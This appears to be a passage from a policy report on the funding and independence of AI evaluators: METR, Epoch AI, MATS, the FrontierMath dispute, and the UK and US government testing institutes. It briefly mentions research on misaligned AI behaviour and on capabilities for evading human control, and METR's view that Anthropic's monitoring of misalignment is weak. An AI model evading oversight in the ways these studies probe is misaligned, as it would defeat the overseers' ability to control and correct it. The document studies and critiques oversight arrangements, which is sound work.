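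Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to a standard checklist question about whether evaluators were currently working for the developer. That was accurate, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the conflict. Bak-Coleman adds that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's report on four developers, including OpenAI, and that the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

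### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reviews are a useful test of METR's independence because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the claim.

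The October review covered another claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that it probably was, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

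Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR has criticised a company whose cooperation it needs, and it doesn't seem to have lost access as a result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company began giving a METR team access close to an employee's five months after the critical May review. The publication terms also seem to have improved, from a veto in October to what METR described in November as a right to redact non-public information.

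These reviews are limited as evidence. In both autumn reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk was low, the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic's business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also named METR in September as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier developer, so dropping METR over a harsh review would have been embarrassing. A less prominent evaluator might not have had that protection.

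### The funders of 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers the whole field rather than METR alone. It traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and tests. Each evaluation was matched to the organisation that carried it out, then to that organisation's funders.

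Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally. Outsiders did the remaining 32%, about 166 evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding, a significantly greater concentration than chance would produce. To illustrate the logic of such a test, suppose ten evaluators each drew one funder at random from a list of ten. The probability that five or more would draw the same funder is only about 1.6%, so chance would be a poor explanation if five evaluators actually shared a funder.

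That is a low bar, however, because nobody expects funders to choose evaluators at random. Some funders are much richer than others, and few are interested in AI. The result shows that the field depends on a small group of funders, but it can't show that they have influenced any findings.

The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so funding could be more or less concentrated than it appears. It also counts only evaluations that developers cited, so it would miss an outside report that a developer disliked and left out of its system card. The number of evaluations is a poor measure of effort, since a two-month laboratory trial and an afternoon's benchmark run can each count as one.

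### Epoch AI's largest donor

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Unlike METR, it publishes the size of its larger donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more since 2022, so outsiders can calculate how much it depends on each donor. By far the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

| Donor | Listed donations | Share |
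|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,246,000 | 2.5% |
| Five other donors | $965,000 | 1.9% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

One grant of $22.7 million, from October 2026, makes up almost half of the total. Without it, Coefficient's share would still be about 92%.

These are shares of Epoch's total listed donations. The total leaves out smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and paid work for clients such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government. But this other income would have to exceed $45 million to bring Coefficient's share below half.

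Epoch's main safeguard is editorial independence. Before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will have full control over what it publishes. This protects its reports from funders who want to change the text, but a funder can still decide not to renew a grant.

### Depending on one funder

A funder that provides most of a field's money can set the field's agenda without commenting on a report. Evaluators know which proposals the funder has supported before, so they write similar ones. Risks that it considers unimportant may go unstudied, and outsiders will see nothing wrong in the studies that do appear.

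*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on AI safety funding, estimates that Coefficient provides 30–40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. This estimate needs some caution because the essay gives $336 million both as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. Still, Coefficient evidently sees the concentration of funding as a problem too, since it has published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

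The essay also quotes a job advertisement in which Coefficient describes a shift towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". Coefficient would identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and help them start organisations to fill those gaps. This may get neglected tests built efficiently, but it also gives one grantmaker a say in which evaluators exist.

The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was hardly neutral, because Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million. Developers had also made some of his tools redundant by releasing similar features.

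Grants can also end suddenly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research they fund. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants ended.

Redwood Research's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop may reflect accounting rather than the loss of a funder, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year a donor commits it. A charity can then report almost no new income while it spends the grant as planned. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for a little over two more years at that rate. Reserves like these allow an organisation to lose a funder without closing immediately.

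Critics of concentrated funding also have to consider what would happen without the main funder. If Coefficient had given Epoch nothing and no one else had replaced that money, Epoch's listed donations would have totalled $2.2 million over more than four years, and many of its studies would probably not exist.

### Donors with stakes in developers

Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through a philanthropic organization called Good Ventures. Gyges points out that Coefficient's main funders are also investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Coefficient, Tallinn and that fund account for 98% of the listed donations to Epoch.

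There are personal ties as well. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR is less directly connected to this money than Epoch. According to Gyges, its recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research organisation. If that grant was part of the $71 million, it made up about 14% of the total. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits he can't prove this.

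Anthropic's criteria would not exclude these links. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially, but an evaluator can meet both conditions while its largest donor owns shares in that company.

Some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, so they no longer get richer when a developer's value rises. The charity still has a financial interest, because it will have more to give away if the shares do well. A charity with $1 billion of a developer's shares would lose $10 million if their price fell by 1%, as much as the RAND programme gave METR. Selling the shares would end the conflict of interest. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), which should make its shares easier to sell.

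Coefficient Giving also forbids its staff to trade on confidential information or to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules address what a grant officer might gain personally, but not what the donors own.

There is little evidence that these stakes have influenced anyone. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found none that Karnofsky's job had directly affected Coefficient's grants. It also describes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices and gets most of its money from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's rating, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, though it ranks Anthropic first, which could look like favouritism. We don't know what ratings SaferAI would have given with a different donor, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its methods.

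### Bak-Coleman's argument

Bak-Coleman argues that the structure as a whole undermines evaluators' claim to be independent, though he doesn't accuse any of them of falsifying a report. The same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

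He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry. If people who had invested in BP and Shell funded a charity, and the charity funded the groups that checked those companies for pollution, few people would call the groups independent, even though the money came through a charity.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that donors have transferred their stakes and former employees have sold their shares. He answers that independence depends partly on whether the public can reasonably trust the evaluator, which individual good behaviour doesn't settle. On this view, METR's criticism of Anthropic is also an incomplete defence. It is evidence that METR was candid in those reviews, but the public still needs a reason to trust the reports in which METR finds nothing alarming.

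The comparison with oil is imperfect. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, not by selling AI models, and many donors in this field give because they think AI is dangerous, so they may want to hear bad news about it. But Bak-Coleman is right that METR's test, applied to donors, would be hard to pass without fuller disclosure. A reasonable person who learned that an evaluator's main funder owned shares in the company under review might well trust the review less. METR could partly address this concern by publishing the size of each large donation, as Epoch does, along with any stake the donor holds in a developer.

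### Political attacks on effective altruism

Many of these donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks.

This has become a political problem for evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the movement and to the developers they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.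 AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at developers are well placed to evaluate models.

The two kinds of tie could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. A donor who fears a catastrophe might welcome an alarming report, while a donor with shares in the developer, or an evaluator with friends there, might prefer a reassuring one. METR's October review would have fully satisfied neither preference, since it found the risk low but Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Still, the biases don't necessarily cancel out, and critics who distrust METR can attribute an alarming or a reassuring report to one of them.

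*The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay on the politics of AI testing, points out that the donors who fund evaluators often also fund policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then say that the policy groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' income, even if everyone involved sincerely believes the tests are needed. The essay recommends separating evaluators from the policy groups. Evaluators would become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire them.

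That would make evaluators less dependent on a few philanthropists, but only if those other buyers had enough money. Otherwise the evaluators would have to sell to developers, and the problems of the client-pays model would return.

### Donations from AI wealth

Evaluators that refuse money linked to developers may soon forgo much larger sums. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* projects from reported ownership stakes that this could amount to $37.8 billion. One-thousandth of that, $37.8 million, would be more than half of METR's $71 million. Anthropic has also made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz.

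The founders have not said which organisations they will support. METR's rule would bar it from taking their money while they work at Anthropic, even through a fund whose grants they direct. It is less clear whether the rule would bar a grant from a fund that held Anthropic shares but chose its grantees independently. As worded, the rule covers only employees, so it would no longer apply to a founder who left Anthropic but kept the shares.

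## Free model access and the FrontierMath benchmark

METR refuses developers' money but accepts free use of their models. It acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. An evaluator can't pay salaries with free tokens, but the tokens are effectively income, because without them it would have to buy model use or run smaller tests.

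If a developer gave an evaluator $500,000 in cash and the evaluator spent it all on the developer's models, the developer would get its cash back, and the evaluator could run the same tests as with $500,000 of free use. OpenAI treats cash and free use as alternatives, since it counts API credits (prepaid use of its models) as a form of compensation for assessors.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged to potential donors in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included what developers provide.

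### What the published figures reveal

METR doesn't publish the value of the free tokens it receives, but a theft gave some idea of how large the supply is. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key, a password that lets software use a model, from a METR researcher's server. According to METR (2026), the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, which a developer had given METR for free.

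METR was slow to notice the theft because its own evaluations use large volumes of tokens and because it wasn't paying for them, so there was "no natural token spend ceiling". A year of use at the thieves' rate would have cost about $10.4 million. METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax filing. This suggests that METR could draw on a supply worth more than its whole budget, though it doesn't show how much METR normally uses.

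METR didn't name the developer that donated the credits. ProPublica lists $13.6 million in contributions to METR for 2024, with no separate figure for free model use. So outsiders can't tell which developer METR would find hardest to replace.

MATS, a charity that trains AI safety researchers, discloses more. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists donated model access alongside cash gifts, with the donor, the date and usually an estimated value:

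| Donor | Date | Estimated value |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Late 2024 | $35,000 |
| Google | November 2025 | $100,000 |
| Thinking Machines | November 2025 | Not given |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $120,000 |

MATS also lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, so Google's gift was worth about 0.5% of that amount. MATS could presumably lose the gift without much trouble. MATS doesn't explain on the page how it estimated the values, how much of the access it used, or whether the donors could withdraw it.

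List prices can exaggerate what a gift is worth to the recipient, because people use more of something when it is free. If MATS would have bought only $30,000 of Google's services, the $100,000 gift saved it $30,000. A useful disclosure would therefore give the amount used and the assumed price as well as the total.

### When losing free tokens would stop the work

An evaluator can estimate its dependence by multiplying the tokens it uses by their list price:

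annual cost = runs per year × tokens per run × price per token

Model usage for an ordinary benchmark costs little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a mathematics benchmark of 338 problems, with a limit of one million tokens per problem. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt at every problem would cost at most $1,690.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can need far more tokens. Suppose it tests ten models a year with 1,000 runs each, about as many runs as METR uses for one time-horizon estimate. The table compares the cost of these runs, at $5 per million tokens, with a hypothetical small evaluator's budget and METR's 2024 spending.

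| Tokens per run | Tokens per year | Annual cost | Share of a $1.5 million budget | Share of METR's 2024 spending |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 10 billion | $50,000 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 million | 100 billion | $500,000 | 33% | 6% |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | $5 million | 333% | 61% |

If each evaluator could move 10% of its budget to model use, the small one could pay for up to 3 million tokens per run, and one with METR's 2024 budget could pay for about 16 million. At $25 per million tokens, both limits would be a fifth as high. The calculation covers only evaluations, but METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering.

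METR could now afford even the most expensive case. Four years at $5 million a year would cost $20 million, or 28% of the $71 million it has raised in commitments. The small evaluator would have to stop testing or use fewer tokens.

An evaluator that lost its free tokens might test a model with fewer tokens and still publish the result, which could be worse than stopping the evaluation. Models performed worse on a smaller token budget in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking evaluation, so the published result could understate the model's abilities. The developer would then benefit from withdrawing the tokens.

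Free access also costs the developer less than it saves the evaluator. The evaluator would have to pay the full $5 million to replace the donated model use, but the developer could provide it for less, since its list price presumably includes a profit margin.

### OpenAI's purchase of FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for a test to be built and receive valuable rights to it in return. OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built in 2024. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than dangerous capabilities, but evaluators who write tests for developers could face the same conflict of interest.

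Epoch AI approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI provided money and technical expertise, and commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns the problems and received the solutions, except for a set that Epoch later decided to hold back. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

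Epoch AI lists the contract but not its value. A commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. But the commenter assumed about 1,000 problems. With 300, the same method gives roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the partnership, but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored a little over 25%, while Fortune (2025) notes that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

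Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The more than 60 contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into common online tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but not which one.

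OpenAI's contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

A contractor made the arrangement widely known in January 2025 by complaining about it in a forum post. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and said Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a held-out set allowed Epoch to verify models' abilities independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing that set and couldn't yet vouch for o3's score.

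Epoch then published its clarification. It was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

### What critics suspected

Epoch has admitted the disclosure failures. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or reported a false score. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, and Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate. But outsiders couldn't check either claim, and a verbal promise gave them little to rely on.

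Some commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* worried about a subtler advantage. A developer that has the questions and answers can run the benchmark on many small experimental models, then keep the changes that raise the score. This could speed up its research without any training on the problems. A rival receiving only an occasional score from Epoch couldn't do the same. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this for o3, but the possibility helps explain why exclusive access was valuable and why contributors might have objected to it, since some may have joined to help warn the public about dangerous AI rather than to help a developer improve its models.

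Suspicion grew when the public version of o3 scored lower in Epoch's test than in OpenAI's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes several innocent explanations from Epoch. OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Another testing organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, said the public model differed from the version it had tested before release.

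The held-out problems later provided a better check, because if OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the problems whose answers OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

| | OpenAI had the answers | Epoch held the answers back |
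|---|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out. These results are decent evidence against a very large advantage on the problems whose answers OpenAI had. But the samples are small, and for Tiers 1–3 a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on those problems.

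The protection is also stronger in Tier 4, where Epoch withholds the questions as well as the answers. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has every question, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the held-out ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. Nothing links these errors to OpenAI's funding, but keeping a benchmark private leaves fewer people to spot its mistakes. Epoch lists a 2026 data audit of FrontierMath among its work with OpenAI, so OpenAI was also involved in checking the benchmark it had funded.

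### Replacing or protecting free model use

An evaluator could use money from donors or the public to pay list price for its tokens. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for a compute budget. At $5 per million tokens, the grant would buy 120 billion tokens, enough for the middle case in the worked example but only 12% of the most expensive one. Paying would also give evaluators a bill to check, which might have helped METR notice the theft sooner. But the money would go to the developers, who need it least, and the evaluator would have less to spend on staff.

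Evaluators could start publishing the value of their free model use now, at almost no cost. METR could follow MATS's example and report yearly totals for each developer without revealing details of unreleased models. Readers could then see how much METR would have to pay to replace each developer's free access. But disclosure wouldn't make that access any more secure, and a small evaluator might report free use worth three times its budget and remain just as dependent on it.

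Developers could also give credits to a pool whose neutral administrator decides which evaluators receive them. A developer could then no longer punish one evaluator by cutting off its credits, though it could still give less to the pool. Pooling credits works poorly because an evaluator can't use Google's credits to test an OpenAI model, so if OpenAI left, the other developers' credits wouldn't fill the gap. Evaluators could use a pool of cash to buy access to whichever models they needed, but someone would have to pay list price.

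The strongest protection would be a law requiring developers to give evaluators model use for testing, free or at cost. An evaluator could then criticise a developer without risking that supply, and rival developers would have the same obligation. The law would have to set a realistic amount of use. Ten billion tokens a year would cover the cheapest case in the worked example but only 1% of the most expensive one, and the amount needed will change as models take on longer tasks. If the law set the amount in dollars at list price, a developer could shrink its obligation by raising its prices.

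None of these measures would have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, which arose from what OpenAI bought and what Epoch did not disclose. Epoch has since tried different terms for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the collection, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions and commits to granting it uniformly and never exclusively. Epoch still earns money from the companies whose models it tests, but a developer can no longer pay to prevent its rivals from getting access.

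## The UK and US government institutes and their budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models with government funding, without charging developers or asking donors for money. Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States, although American companies make many more of the models that need testing. Both institutes rely on politicians for their budgets and on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models.

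### What each institute receives

AISI, set up in 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its budget was £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £60 million a year for the following four years "to maintain current operations", a 9% cut before inflation. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the four-year total of £240 million was part of the department's settlement in the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set budgets for several years at once.

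In October 2026, the Treasury promised AISI another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI received it in equal parts over the last three years of the plan, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026). For 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The dollar values below use the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put the extra £120 million at $161 million.

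| Year | AISI (from April) | CAISI (from October) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million ($89 million) | Up to $10 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million ($81 million) | $27 million requested |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Not yet decided |
| Extra money announced in October 2026 | £120 million ($161 million), years not given | None |

The budget documents don't give a headcount for either institute. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, had 93 posts in 2026. NIST expected the requested $16 million increase to support 25 full-time staff in its first year. At that rate, $10 million would support about 16 people, though they can presumably call on other NIST specialists.

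Testing one model for one danger costs $1.04 million in the cheaper version of the worked budget. At that price, CAISI's $10 million would pay for nine assessments and AISI's £60 million would pay for 77, if each institute did nothing else. Two laboratory trials a year like the one Hong and colleagues ran would take 38% of CAISI's budget but about 5% of AISI's.

AISI has argued that a testing budget affects what the tests find, as well as how many can be run. In July 2026 it warned that cheap evaluations could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A government that underfunds its institute may therefore get falsely reassuring results, even if it doesn't intend to.

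### Which models they test

According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos model. The minister was praising the government's own institute, and engaging with a company could mean less than fully testing its model.

AISI also tests models that anyone can download. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI does not need a developer's permission to test open models, so this is the part of its work that a company would find hardest to stop.

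CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models, and its 2026 agreements with three developers gave it wider access to American models. In its budget request, NIST expected CAISI to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 at its existing budget, or eight with the requested increase. By 2029, it expected those numbers to be five and twelve.

### How an appropriation works

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) explains the budget process to NIST's advisers. The president sends Congress a budget request, the House and Senate write their own versions, and the president signs the version they agree on. NIST then draws up a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews. Congress finished the 2026 appropriation in January, nearly four months into the fiscal year it covered, and by June NIST officials were working on their 2028 request.

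Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million to CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, officials who wanted to shrink CAISI could have spent less on it and still met the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole.

Congress has also limited the White House's cuts to NIST. For 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million in total, about $628 million less than before. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, Congress largely preserved core research funding, and the president then proposed cuts again for 2027. Excluding local projects that members of Congress had added, the 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by 28%, from $1.18 billion to $854 million. A House committee's version would cut it by 13%.

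CAISI was a rare exception in that request, which would more than double its budget. But the request would also cut the biotechnology programme at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by 35%, while expanding CAISI's testing for chemical and biological threats. If CAISI relies on that programme's biologists to help design its tests, it could gain evaluators but lose that help.

The British Parliament also votes on spending every year, but in much larger totals. It approves DSIT's budget within the multi-year settlement. For 2026–27, DSIT (2026) sought £15.2 billion for capital spending, which includes research. AISI's £60 million would be about 0.4% of that and has no line of its own, so Members of Parliament can't easily cut or protect it. Ministers can move money between programmes during the year.

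If a budget has a 90% chance of surviving each annual decision intact, it has a 66% chance of surviving four in a row (0.9⁴). That risk could put off a specialist who is considering a long project. A four-year plan reduces the uncertainty only if ministers keep to it.

### New governments and new names

AISI has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute, Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it in February 2025, and Andy Burnham's government increased its funding. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset" in a parliamentary session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

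The institute's public emphasis narrowed with the new name. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

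AISI continued to work on loss of control. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that AISI was studying capabilities that might help AI evade human control, and whether models tend to take misaligned actions. The name change and the new team are evidence of a new priority that affected staffing, but not that older testing stopped.

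AISI's parent department has been less stable. A letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that by September 2026 the minister for AI sat in both the Cabinet Office and a merged business and science department. There is no sign that this interrupted AISI's tests, but after each reorganisation a small directorate has to win the support of new managers.

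In the United States, the institute's purpose changed more sharply, and its name then changed twice. Joe Biden's administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. Donald Trump's administration renamed it CAISI, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

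The administration's 2027 budget request lists aims for CAISI that include global adoption of American AI and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". CAISI would also analyse Chinese models. The request still covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. Much of the technical work therefore resembles what a safety institute would do, but CAISI's stated purpose now includes helping American companies beat foreign competitors.

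### A turbulent year at the American centre

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the next director resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run CAISI since then.

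The White House also took closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, science policy head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre around April. In October, the administration reportedly planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials later told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

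By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and members of Congress began asking why. Some of its work has still become public. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a benchmark provides only the questions, and the public still needs someone to publish how particular models did on them.

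The administration preferred to let developers take the lead. Its framework for frontier AI was voluntary, and a White House official told Curi in September that companies understood what it required: "These people are not 12-year-olds". Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. CAISI's new testing agreements therefore gave it access to more models but no power over their release.

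In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He has since formally established it and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks, but he has not announced any new money for testing. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. Some people hope that closer ties to the president will eventually bring the centre more money.

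### Has politics changed any test results?

Politics has clearly affected who runs the American centre, what the administration wants it to study and what the public can read, but nobody has shown that it changed a test result. Critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Their fear is reasonable, but the centre may also have stopped publishing because it lacks a permanent director or because officials decided to keep sensitive results secret. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

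Researchers could settle the matter by checking whether the gap between AISI's and the American centre's findings on the same models changed after the White House took closer control, much as Jiang and colleagues did with bond ratings. That would require both institutes to keep publishing their tests, which the halt prevents.

It also makes NIST's request for more money look odd, because NIST measures what the increase would achieve by the number of published reports. A centre that publishes nothing would score zero on that measure, though it may still be doing useful confidential work for other parts of government.

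The UK's AISI has given at least one public warning. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, saying they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham quoted the letter to members of Parliament the next day and promised to publish it.

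This shows that AISI's leaders can give a government an alarming message and be heard. It is weaker evidence that they could publish a message the government disliked, because the warning supported Burnham's case just as he was about to make AI the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious danger in a model they had just chosen for public services.

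### Grants and contracts for outside evaluators

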